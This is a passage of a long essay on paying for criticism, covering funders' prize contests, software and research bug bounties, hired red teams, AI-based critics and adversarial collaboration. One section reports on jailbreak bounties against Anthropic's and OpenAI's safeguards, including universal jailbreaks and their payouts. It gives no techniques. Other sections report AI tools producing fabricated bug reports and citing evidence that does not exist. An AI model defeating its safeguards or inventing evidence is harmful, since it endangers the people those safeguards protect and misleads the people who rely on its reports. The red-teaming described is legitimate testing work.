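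If entrants have to guess the cruxes, the funder also learns less when nobody wins. Yonatan Cale, another commenter, worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would treat the unclaimed $1.5m as strong evidence that it was right. The foundation's review catches half of all failures, so when it finds nothing, the foundation's confidence in programme B's evidence rises from 70% to 82%. If a contest would have exposed a flaw only one time in ten, an unclaimed prize should raise that confidence from 70% to only 72%.

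Open Philanthropy published the range of its judges' credences, which ran from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. It kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could tailor an essay to one person's beliefs, but secrecy also makes it harder for entrants to find the points that would change a judge's mind.

GiveWell had the easiest job, because its view was already in public spreadsheets. An entrant could change a number and see how much that affected the result. Even so, GiveWell found that some entrants had proposed changes very close to what it was already doing, because they had missed a calculation in a separate file or misunderstood a parameter with an unclear name.

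### Setting the question and the threshold

The Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved the 15% figure down to 7% or up to 35%. It offered the same prize for moving the 2043 figure to 10% or 45%, or the 2100 figure down to 30%. It asked for large shifts because they would be easier to recognize and have clearer consequences for its grants.

The fund had also said it might be wrong because AI could matter as much as it thought while its grants addressed the wrong part of the problem. Michael Dickens pointed out that nobody could win one of the big prizes by showing this, or by showing that some other cause mattered more. He added that it would be very hard to cut the catastrophe estimate from 15% to 1.5%, but that it might be much easier to make a tenfold change in the fund's estimate of the cost of solving the problem, which would affect the value of its grants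 just as much. Beckstead answered that the contest was an experiment, and that the fund wanted to start with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

That is a reasonable defence for a first attempt, but even the probability questions were somewhat ambiguous. A commenter called TruePath pointed out that by 2070 AI would probably play some part in any nuclear war, if only by supplying intelligence to the people who launched the missiles. An entrant could therefore raise the estimate by arguing that AI would be among the causes of almost any catastrophe, without saying anything useful about AI. TruePath promised to enter such arguments unless the fund ruled them out.

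GiveWell tied its threshold more closely to a decision, requiring a critique to imply a change of roughly 10% or more in a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness. It listed six analyses behind programmes it had already funded heavily and might fund again. It wouldn't give prizes for suggesting new programmes or for arguments based only on intuition. The scope was as narrow as the Future Fund's, but any critique within it could affect a grant GiveWell was about to make.

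Under Schukraft and Favaloro's looser test, an essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate, changing how the judge spread probability across dates, or identifying a crux that showed what to research next. Changes of belief counted for 67% of the assessment and clearer concepts for 33%. This test rewards more kinds of useful work, but entrants can't tell in advance what will be enough to win.

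The foundation could avoid some of these problems by stating its decision as well as its credence. If it announces that it will switch from programme B to programme A once its credence falls below 57%, critics can see that they should challenge the evidence for B. It could also invite arguments that A is better than everyone thinks, since these could change the same decision.

### Choosing the judges

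All three funders judged their own contests, so to award a prize they had to admit a mistake in public and pay the entrant who pointed it out. The Future Fund acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that this had been an error.

Two older prizes show how much the result depends on who judges. In 2013 the American writer Sam Harris offered $20,000 to anyone who could persuade him, in 1,000 words or fewer, that the central argument of his book *The Moral Landscape* was wrong. The book argues that science can determine moral values. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt publicly predicted that Harris wouldn't change his mind. More than 400 people entered, but none persuaded Harris, so he didn't pay the $20,000. He had also promised $2,000 for the best essay, to be chosen by Russell Blackford, a philosopher who had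 criticized the book. Blackford chose an essay by Ryan Born, who received the $2,000 without having to persuade Harris.

In 2011 Stefan Lanka, a German biologist who denies that the measles virus exists, offered €100,000 for a scientific publication that proved the virus existed and gave its diameter. He was the only judge. David Bardens, a doctor, sent him six papers, and Lanka refused to pay. In 2015 a regional court in Ravensburg ordered him to pay, after an expert witness concluded that the papers together proved the virus existed. A higher court in Stuttgart reversed the decision in 2016. It held that a person who offers a reward may set its terms, and that Lanka had asked for a single publication, not six. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let that ruling stand.

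Unlike Lanka, a foundation has something to gain from losing the argument, because a $50,000 prize is small compared with the benefit of not giving $10m to the wrong programme. Its financial conflict of interest is therefore mild. Pride and reputation are probably bigger problems, as is the difficulty of recognizing a good argument that starts from unfamiliar assumptions.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, raised this last problem with both AI funders. He argued that people in their circle held strong and unusual views on AI, and that like-minded people tend to reinforce one another's errors. He wrote that an ordinary foundation would put one or two of its own staff on a prize panel and fill the rest with outside experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but kept the judging in-house, because the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's thinking and an outsider would find it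 harder to represent that thinking. Another commenter, Larks, gave the example of a panel that included a social conservative. An entrant could win with arguments that appealed to her but didn't convince Open Philanthropy, which would then learn nothing.

Larks is right if the funder will act on its own beliefs whatever the panel says. David Mathers suggested that the funder instead commit in advance to acting on the judgment of a more diverse group. Few funders would give up that much control, and without such a commitment, outside judges mostly protect the entrants.

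The Future Fund's compromise gave entrants some protection. A second jury of superforecasters, chosen by the company Good Judgment, would look for entries that it thought should have won one of the $500,000 to $1.5m prizes but hadn't. The fund would pay at least $200,000 for up to one such entry on each question. A good entrant could therefore still be paid even if the fund stubbornly refused to change its mind. Harris's $2,000 prize worked in much the same way.

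The Future Fund allowed no appeal of its decisions. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* required binding arbitration of disputes, and entrants gave up the right to a judge or jury. These terms protect a funder from a lawsuit like Bardens's, but they leave a disappointed entrant with little to rely on except the funder's reputation.

### Giving entrants time and reading their work

The Future Fund gave entrants three months. Linch, a commenter, thought this suited people who already had an argument in their heads or in an abandoned draft, and that finding a new one would take six months or a year. Most people have jobs and can't take a month off at short notice. Open Philanthropy's contest in effect gave entrants longer, since it accepted anything published between 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund announced its prize, and the end of May 2023. GiveWell allowed about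 two months, which was probably enough to check an existing spreadsheet. It set the deadline so it could consider the entries before allocating a large share of its money for the year.

The Future Fund did not promise to read every entry. It planned to rely partly on researchers and other people it trusted to point out entries worth reading, and it would not explain why it had ignored the rest. One commenter replied that about half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no votes or comments online, and would have been easy to miss if Open Philanthropy hadn't promised to read every entry. Geoffrey Miller thought that online votes would help the judges sort through hundreds of essays. Guy Raveh objected that the people voting on those forums mostly shared the fund's views already. The superforecasters wouldn't have found the overlooked entries, because they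 too would have seen only entries that were popular or nominated.

Reading every entry does not take very long. Schukraft and Favaloro warned entrants that judges would find it harder to engage with essays of more than 5,000 words. If all 135 of Open Philanthropy's entries had been that long, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 45 hours to read them all once. Open Philanthropy split the work into three rounds. A screening panel first checked, without seeing the authors' names, that each essay was a good-faith entry. Judges then chose at least 24 finalists and, in the last round, six winners.

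GiveWell promised to read and consider every entry, assign at least one experienced researcher to each, and reply in full to the winners and runners-up. It limited each person to three entries. The promise seems about right for a funder with a small staff.

### Setting the payouts

| | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest prizes | $500,000 for reaching a stated threshold; $1.5m for a still larger shift | Two of $50,000 | Two of $20,000 |
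| Middle prizes | $200,000 for a new standard statement or critique of its position | Two of $37,500 | Eight of $5,000 |
| Smallest prizes | Three of $50,000 and at least three of $15,000 | Two of $25,000 | 39 of $500 |
| Total | At least $195,000 promised | $225,000 awarded | $99,500 awarded |

The fund offered $1.5m prizes for arguments that moved its catastrophe estimate, or its estimate for AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75%. Nuño Sempere objected to the thresholds because entrants would usually prefer a certain payment to a 10% chance of one ten times as large, and because someone who moved the fund most of the way to a threshold might get nothing. He proposed paying in proportion to the shift, although paying people to change an estimate gives them a reason to disclose their evidence selectively.

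Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth much less than their size suggests. Suppose a funder thinks two possibilities are equally likely and splits its budget equally between preparing for each. An argument that raises its credence in one of them to 51% moves 1% of the budget, and that money does about 1% more good than before. An argument that raises it to 60% moves 10% of the budget, and that money does about 10% more good, so the larger shift is worth about a hundred times as much.

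The calculation assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each extra dollar spent on a possibility does less good than the last. Under that assumption, moving the Future Fund's catastrophe estimate from 15% to 75% would be worth about seven times as much as moving it to 35%, though the prize was only three times as large. For a funder with a single decision threshold, like the foundation, a shift that doesn't cross the threshold is usually worth nothing.

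Arguments that make a funder more confident in its current view can also be valuable. A commenter, Pablo, pointed out that a more confident fund might spend more now, since it would have less reason to wait for better information. Beckstead thought that a prize for such arguments would be hard to explain, and that his own view would become more robust mainly through seeing the best arguments for different views. People who agreed with him could still win $200,000 by writing the new standard reference on one of the questions.

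GiveWell paid $500 to every qualifying entry that didn't win a larger prize, for a total of $19,500. It capped these prizes at 50, so they could cost at most $25,000. The payment compensates losing entrants a little and shows that the funder values their work, though $500 is too little to motivate serious research on its own.

A large prize is also worth less if the sponsor may not be able to pay it. Beckstead told people who had already started writing entries that they were now very unlikely to be paid, and encouraged them to save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest, where the top prize was $50,000. A sponsor could reassure entrants by putting the prize money in an account that its creditors can't reach.

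### Announcing the results and reporting what changed

A contest may attract entries without changing anyone's beliefs, and any change in beliefs may not lead to a different decision. Entries are the easiest of these to count. Open Philanthropy received 135, and GiveWell received 49 that met its criteria. But a high count mostly reflects good publicity and generous prizes, and judges have to spend time on every extra entry.

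Open Philanthropy published less about how far its judges' beliefs had moved. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed the six winning essays, most of which gave reasons to worry less about AI. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its views, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the entries "as collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the contest had been looking for challenges to Open Philanthropy's views.

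An essay could win without persuading anyone. Schukraft wrote that the judges liked some entries for their clear arguments despite rejecting their conclusions, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, more than any contest winner got, to a forecasting tournament that was not part of the contest but that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views.

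The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody could tell which points the judges had found useful and which they had dismissed, so the effort of writing and judging would probably be wasted. He had already published a rebuttal of one of the two first-prize essays, which argued from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon. He hadn't thought to enter it, and he doubted that anyone else had entered a rebuttal. Before choosing the winners, Open Philanthropy could have published its finalists and offered a small prize for the best reply to each.

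It could also have directly measured how much the judges' views changed. It had collected their credences before the contest, and with almost no extra work it could have asked for them again afterwards and published both sets without names. If the credences hadn't changed, future entrants would at least have known how hard these judges were to persuade.

One of GiveWell's two first prizes went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who proposed several changes to its analysis of water chlorination. Together these would have lowered by 23% the estimated cost-effectiveness of Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme that provides chlorine at water sources in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell accepted only some of the changes and expected its estimate to move by very roughly 5% to 10%, which is at or below the 10% it had asked for. It expected the contest to shift some money between programmes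 but not to change its list of recommended charities.

Noah Haber, the other first-prize winner, argued that GiveWell was probably giving too much to programmes with uncertain evidence. When a funder ranks programmes by noisy estimates, the top ones tend to have estimates that are too high by chance. Haber recommended simulating the range of possible values for each programme, then ranking them by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile.

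In December 2023, GiveWell rejected that rule in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It said it already discounted weak evidence when choosing the inputs to its models, so a second penalty at the end would take its estimates further from what it believed. It planned to publish ranges alongside its best guesses. In its example, it estimated that giving out malaria nets in Uganda was 18 times as valuable as giving cash, with a range from 7 to 27. It also admitted that differences between countries in its malaria net estimates depended heavily on insecticide resistance data that were probably mostly noise. It planned to fix that but expected no large shifts in its grants. A year and a half after it announced the winners, it still hadn't published the promised ranges for its bottom-line estimates.

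Other changes are harder to credit to the contest. Several entrants had criticized the way GiveWell calculated deaths in its malaria net analysis. GiveWell replied that none of them had found the exact problem, and it had prepared a correction months earlier but hadn't published it. In June 2023 GiveWell updated its malaria mortality calculations and its estimate of how many people sleep under each net. Together, these updates raised the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 4% to 27%, depending on the place. At most, the entrants may have got the correction published sooner.

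Even small improvements can justify a contest. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, argues that a funder distributing tens of millions of dollars should pay well for even a fraction of a percent of improvement. GiveWell had recommended about $65m for the water dispensers in January 2022, and a 0.16% improvement on a grant that size would be worth more than all $99,500 in contest prizes.

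GiveWell did eventually change its mind about the dispensers, for a different reason. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant found that Evidence Action, the charity running the programme, had installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned, but that fewer people were using them to treat their water than GiveWell had expected. GiveWell lowered its estimate for the whole grant to five times the value of cash and later decided not to renew it. None of the six changes GiveWell had listed from the prize-winning critique concerned how many people used the dispensers, and someone working from a spreadsheet at home would have struggled to discover that usage was low.

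## Bounties and paid critics

Entrants in GiveWell's contest couldn't count how many villagers used a chlorine dispenser, but they could point to a wrong number in a spreadsheet. A judge can check such an error by opening the same file, so a bounty can pay for it without anyone deciding whether an essay was persuasive. But the buyer learns only about the kinds of fault she listed, and only if somebody looks for them.

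### Writing the terms

Software companies have the most practice at paying people to find faults. In 1995, Netscape offered rewards for reports of faults in its web browser. Many organisations now pay strangers to report security holes, often through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes.

The terms start with the bounty's scope. Ethereum, a blockchain network, pays up to $1m for a serious flaw. Its *Bug bounty* rules exclude typographical errors, faults in its tests and anything that doesn't currently affect the live network. The foundation in the earlier examples might include the code behind programme B's main study and the spreadsheet that converts the study's results into good per dollar, but leave out B's annual report.

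Most bounties grade findings by severity. The developers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, use four grades from LOW to CRITICAL. The buyer has to assign the grade, because a reporter who hopes for the top reward will ask for the top grade. LWN, a Linux news site, describes curl's reporters labelling everything critical.

Each grade needs a price. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist, offers bounties for errors in his own papers. His *Bug Bounty Program* offers a beer for a typo and €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. Prices should probably rise steeply with severity, because trivial errors are common and worth almost nothing to the buyer. Finding an error that leads the foundation to move its $10m from B to A is worth about $0.23m to it. If the foundation paid $2,000 for an error like that and $200 for a wrong decimal place, a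 critic could earn more by finding a dozen wrong decimal places than by finding one error that changes the decision.

Somebody must also confirm each finding, and good terms shift some of that work to the reporter. Chromium's *VRP FAQ*, the guidance for Google's browser bounty, asks for the version number and a demonstration of the fault. Google pays a bonus to reporters who track down the change that introduced the fault. Arslan promises to pay within two months or argue publicly that the report was wrong, with some allowance for illness. Ethereum, by contrast, calls its rewards discretionary and can cancel the programme, so reporters have to rely on its reputation.

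When two people find the same fault, bounty programs usually pay only the first. This discourages people from holding a finding until the price rises, but it also means that a careful second search earns nothing. The curl team keeps a report private until it has dealt with the problem, then publishes the whole exchange. It publishes even the reports that turned out to be wrong, so outsiders can see what people looked for as well as what they found.

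### When reports cost almost nothing to write

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, describes in *The pressure* and earlier blog posts what happened to the project when AI made reports easy to write. Its bounty opened in April 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5% as people sent in plausible AI-written reports of faults that didn't exist, which Stenberg calls "AI slop".

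If 15% of reports identify a real vulnerability, the team reads about seven reports to find one. At 5%, it reads twenty. If each report takes two hours of a developer's time at $75 an hour (invented but modest figures), the cost of checking rises from $1,000 to $3,000 per vulnerability, which is far more than the reward.

Stenberg tried several remedies first. According to LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. HackerOne's reputation scores and programme settings weren't enough either.

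A deposit should work better in theory. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and someone who pastes in machine output has a 2% chance of being right. He earns $20 per report on average. If he must put down $25 and loses it when he is wrong, he loses $4.50 per report on average, while a careful researcher with a 30% chance still expects to earn more than $280. Stenberg decided against charging because he expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and he thought a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

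curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It briefly moved its reporting to another platform, then returned to HackerOne in March without rewards. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the slop had gone and the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was back to 15% to 16%. But there were about twice as many reports as in 2025, and almost all showed signs of AI help.

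Ending curl's bounty may well have helped reduce junk reports, but money alone can't explain the flood, because Ruby, Node and Rails, other open-source projects that paid bounties, had seen nothing comparable. AI tools also improved during those months, so people who submitted nonsense in 2025 might have submitted something useful in April 2026 whether or not anyone paid them.

Good reports were a burden too. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its developers could rest. Its October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first rated HIGH since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

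When faults are easy to find, a buyer gets more from paying people to confirm and fix them than from raising the reward for finding them. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to fund developers. Some sponsors have also lowered their rewards. Lyons (2026) reported in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, cut its payments for critical flaws by more than 75%.

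Curl's experience without rewards probably doesn't carry over to the foundation. A researcher gains some fame for finding a flaw in software that almost everyone uses, but not for finding one in a charity's spreadsheet, so the foundation would probably still have to pay. It could limit the number of bad reports by inviting only critics it already trusts, but it would then miss a stranger who knows something those critics don't.

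### Paying for errors in published research

ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, invites and pays reviewers to look for errors in highly cited psychology papers. Its founders select the papers, recruit a reviewer for each and ask the authors for their data and code. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) lists the payments. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

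The reviewer's fee pays for the search, and the bonus gives him a reason to search hard. Paying the authors is more unusual. A team that expects embarrassment has little reason to hand over its data, and 500 francs gives it a small one. That doesn't seem to be enough. By August 2024, only 17 of 134 selected papers had their authors' agreement. Some authors no longer had the data.

The first review, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, found only minor errors. It covered 10% of the studies Wessel had drawn on, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, and Wessel found more mistakes when he rechecked them himself. He then ran a simulation that estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

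Malte Elson (2025) reported in *The ERROR project* that ERROR had published four full reviews by July 2025. In one of them, ERROR found a major error affecting a core conclusion of a paper by Hehman and colleagues, which linked police use of lethal force to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR (2025) recommended a correction, and Hehman and colleagues publicly thanked the people who had checked their work.

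One major error in four papers is a striking rate, but the sample is tiny and the authors had all volunteered. Researchers who suspect that their code is a mess are less likely to volunteer, so the rate among all highly cited papers could be higher. ERROR was also well behind schedule. It had planned about 100 reviews in four years on a budget of 250,000 francs, or 2,500 francs a paper. A clean paper costs up to 1,500 francs and one with a major error up to 3,750, so the budget would run short if many papers had major errors.

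A reader of Elson's account worried that an author might plant an error and split the bounty with a friend. ERROR doesn't let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The fraud would also pay badly, because the paper would first have to become influential. The risk would be greater in a programme that paid for errors in new manuscripts.

Checking papers by machine is already much cheaper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts examined 316 of its findings and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most papers had several mistakes, so anyone who paid a flat rate per error would spend a lot of money without learning which papers to stop relying on.

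The number of errors is also a poor measure of how much damage they do. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe a newer auditing project whose first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. They also counted 26 clinical guidelines that had cited the flawed trials. The guideline count is closer to what a buyer cares about, but someone would still have to work out which recommendations depended on those trials.

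### Bounties for failures of AI safeguards

AI developers use bounties to test the safeguards that stop their models from helping with dangerous requests. They pay most for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions.

Anthropic ran two such tests on classifiers, separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. In the first (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype had an unfair advantage because it also refused many harmless requests.

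In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. In May it launched another bounty, run by invitation through HackerOne, with rewards of up to $25,000.

OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A team that answered all ten using several different methods could win $10,000. OpenAI made a similar $25,000 offer for GPT-5 later that year. It vetted applicants and made them sign confidentiality agreements, which is sensible when a winning entry could help someone make a weapon. But these restrictions also prevent outsiders from knowing how hard people tried, so they can't learn anything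 from an unclaimed reward.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that B's main study has a serious fault, and that hunters would find such a fault 60% of the time. Out of 100 studies like this, 20 have the fault and hunters find 12 of them. The other 88 bounties go unclaimed, and 8 of those studies are faulty, so an unclaimed bounty lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 9%. If so few people looked that hunters would find a fault only 5% of the time, 99 bounties would go unclaimed and 19 of those studies would be faulty, so an unclaimed bounty would lower the chance only to 19%.

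In general, if the prior chance of a fault is p and the chance that searchers would find it is d, the chance after silence is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

The reward affects d, because people search only if it pays. In the example, a lone hunter who would find the fault 60% of the time has a 12% chance of collecting. If a proper search takes 50 hours, worth $2,500 at $50 an hour, the bounty has to reach about $21,000 to justify the search, and more if several hunters compete. If a $5,000 bounty goes unclaimed, it is probably because nobody competent looked.

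The bounty has to grow as the fault becomes less likely, reaching about $83,000 at a 5% prior. The foundation would still pay $2,500 on average, so it might as well pay one critic that sum as a fee. The fee guarantees that someone starts looking but not that they look carefully, which is a good reason to add a bonus, as ERROR does.

The foundation can also try to measure d. It could plant known errors in a copy of the spreadsheet and count how many the critics catch. Or it could check how many errors are found by more than one critic. Suppose one critic finds 10 errors, another finds 12, and 6 are the same. The second critic has caught 6 of the first one's 10, or 60%, which suggests that her 12 are about 60% of the total. There would then be about 20 errors, of which the two have found 16.

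That estimate assumes the critics search independently. Two people who run the same AI tool will find and miss many of the same errors, so the estimate will be too low. Stenberg has noticed that curl receives very detailed duplicate reports that people writing on their own would not have produced.

A failure to find flaws is also evidence only about the version that people tested. Testers spent 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the public broke its replacement within a week.

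### Hiring critics directly

In 2020, the psychologists Nicholas Coles, Leo Tiokhin, Daniël Lakens and colleagues ran the Red Team Challenge, in which they paid five critics to look for problems in one of Coles's manuscripts. Each critic received $200, plus $100 for every critical problem they found. Ruben Arslan served as a neutral arbiter, so Coles didn't have to rule on complaints about his own work.

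The critics reported 107 problems, and Arslan judged 18 of them critical. If each of the 18 earned the full bonus, the team spent $2,800, or about $156 per critical problem. That seems cheap, although the figure leaves out the time Arslan spent on the reports. The exercise covered only one manuscript and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the problems ordinary peer reviewers would have caught.

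GiveWell did something similar in 2023, but with its own staff as the critics. They looked for weaknesses in the research behind its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell predicted that fixing these would lead it to make $5m to $40m of grants in 2024 that it otherwise wouldn't have made, and to drop $5m to $40m of others, out of about $325m.

GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) estimates that the exercise led to about $37m of extra grants and prevented about $20m, out of roughly $340m. Both figures fall within the ranges GiveWell had predicted. They are its own rough guesses about what it would otherwise have done, but few funders publish even rough estimates of this kind.

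Most of the change came from GiveWell's mistake of relying on a single source for how many people die of each disease in each place. When its researchers compared several sources, they found they had badly underestimated malaria in Chad and overestimated it in the Nigerian state of Anambra. GiveWell put more than $29m into malaria programmes in Chad and decided not to renew its mosquito net campaign in Anambra.

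Another mistake looked just as serious but changed no grants. GiveWell had assumed that 5% to 10% of young children would have nets without its campaigns, but the better figure was 25% to 30%. The correction lowered the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, but the net campaigns were still good enough to fund. A bounty based on the size of the correction would have paid a lot for this finding.

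As with GiveWell's research grants, only a fraction of the money moved counts as gain. But even a 10% gain on the extra $37m (an invented figure) would be worth $3.7m, enough to pay for a lot of staff time.

The internal exercise changed far more than the public contest had. GiveWell's staff could talk to the people who produced the mortality data, spend months on a problem and see which grants were coming up, while outsiders had two months and a published spreadsheet. But the staff already knew about the 10 areas needing more work and had given them low priority, so they needed time and permission to pursue them more than someone to point them out.

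Projects can also hire outside specialists for a short, intense search. In June 2026 an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl and reported 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* counted one as a confirmed vulnerability. The developers knew that a competent person had spent a week looking, so the absence of worse findings is more reassuring than an unclaimed bounty would be.

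### Using AI as the critic

Several weeks of staff time is too much to spend on every grant, so between May and September 2025 GiveWell tried using AI models as critics in six areas, including water chlorination, syphilis treatment and bed nets. The model first summarised the academic literature. It then read GiveWell's research, generated 20 to 30 possible objections and kept about 15 that seemed new and important. GiveWell's own researchers judged the results.

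About 15% of the AI critiques of GiveWell's research were useful, according to its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). The rest were mostly misunderstandings or too minor to matter. Some cited evidence that didn't exist, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. Each report took staff about 15 minutes to set up and an hour to review.

Across the six areas, GiveWell listed 17 issues worth investigating, 6 of which it had not considered before. Staff spent 75 minutes on each area, so each new issue took a little over an hour to find. One was that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine. Another was that malnourished children might appear to recover partly because programmes first weigh them when they are at their worst. GiveWell didn't expect any of this to change its grants much, and it still had to pay for someone to follow up the new issues.

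A commenter on GiveWell's forum post asked whether researchers would have learned more by spending the same time reading the literature themselves. GiveWell hadn't tested this rigorously. Its staff thought the AI was worth using on syphilis, where it found studies they hadn't seen, but not on bed nets, which they had studied for years. This is roughly as expected, since a critic who mainly points to published research is little help to someone who has already read it.

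In *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, an outside developer replied that the workflow was at fault. He divided the job among several AI agents. Some investigated narrow questions, one checked every citation, one ran the numbers through GiveWell's spreadsheet, and others debated the remaining critiques. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 critiques passed these checks, with no invented evidence, and the computing cost about $30.

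The 28 out of 31 isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because the developer's own AI filters judged the first set and GiveWell's researchers judged the second. He acknowledged that the filters might be too lenient. Another commenter pointed out that he had also used a different model, so the improvement might not come from the workflow at all. But GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system and found it worked better than the original, which gives the developer's argument some support.

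By December 2025 GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% of critiques were relevant, and a staff member expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. Curl's experience also suggests that AI review is worthwhile. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 findings from an AI scanner and confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. The other 4 were not bugs, and the fix recommended for one of them would have created the vulnerability described in the finding.

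### Getting opponents to work together

All these methods suit faults that a judge can confirm. When two groups of experts disagree about the conclusion itself, a buyer can instead pay them to work out why. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called one version of this *adversarial collaboration*. The opponents agree on a test, then run it and publish the result together, often with a neutral third party to settle disputes.

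Kahneman used the method himself. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising for most others. It helped that the two sides had data that could settle their dispute.

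The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast the chance of human extinction and other disasters, first alone and then in teams, and exchanged written arguments for months.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For the distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, because nobody could wait until 2100 to be paid. A participant could do this well by understanding the other side's view while still rejecting it. The organisers also rewarded good explanations and persuading others.

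Participants' views barely converged. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), were puzzled that participants had moved so little despite having good reasons to persuade one another.

One possible explanation was that the participants hadn't engaged with one another closely enough. So in 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

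The discussions did show that much of the disagreement was about how soon very bad outcomes from AI could happen. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to such outcomes, including some short of extinction, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. A funder that had paid for a change of mind would have got almost nothing for its money, but one deciding what to research next would have learned to look for evidence about timing.

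Some of that evidence arrived in 2025, when the Institute scored the tournament's forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the less accurate ones.

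## Paying two opposed advocates

A decision maker can hire two opposed advocates and reward the winner, instead of asking opponents to collaborate. Courts work roughly this way, and so do governments in which spending ministries argue for bigger budgets while the finance ministry argues for cuts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave the standard economic defence of this arrangement, which is that two partisans who each investigate one side can cost much less than one neutral investigator who looks at both.

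### Why a neutral investigator stops halfway

Suppose the foundation has no favorite and will split its $10m equally between programmes A and B unless it learns something that favors one of them. Looking for evidence for one programme costs a researcher $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If the foundation receives evidence for only one programme, it gives that programme all the money. If it receives evidence for both, the findings cancel out and it splits the money equally, as it would if nobody had found anything.

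The argument also assumes that pay can depend on the decision but not on the evidence. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) sets out an early version of the model and defends this assumption by arguing that good evidence is hard to describe in advance. For example, a lawyer's fee can depend on winning and on the damages, but not on how well the lawyer argued. Tirole admits that the assumption is too strong, since people close to a decision often remember who argued well.

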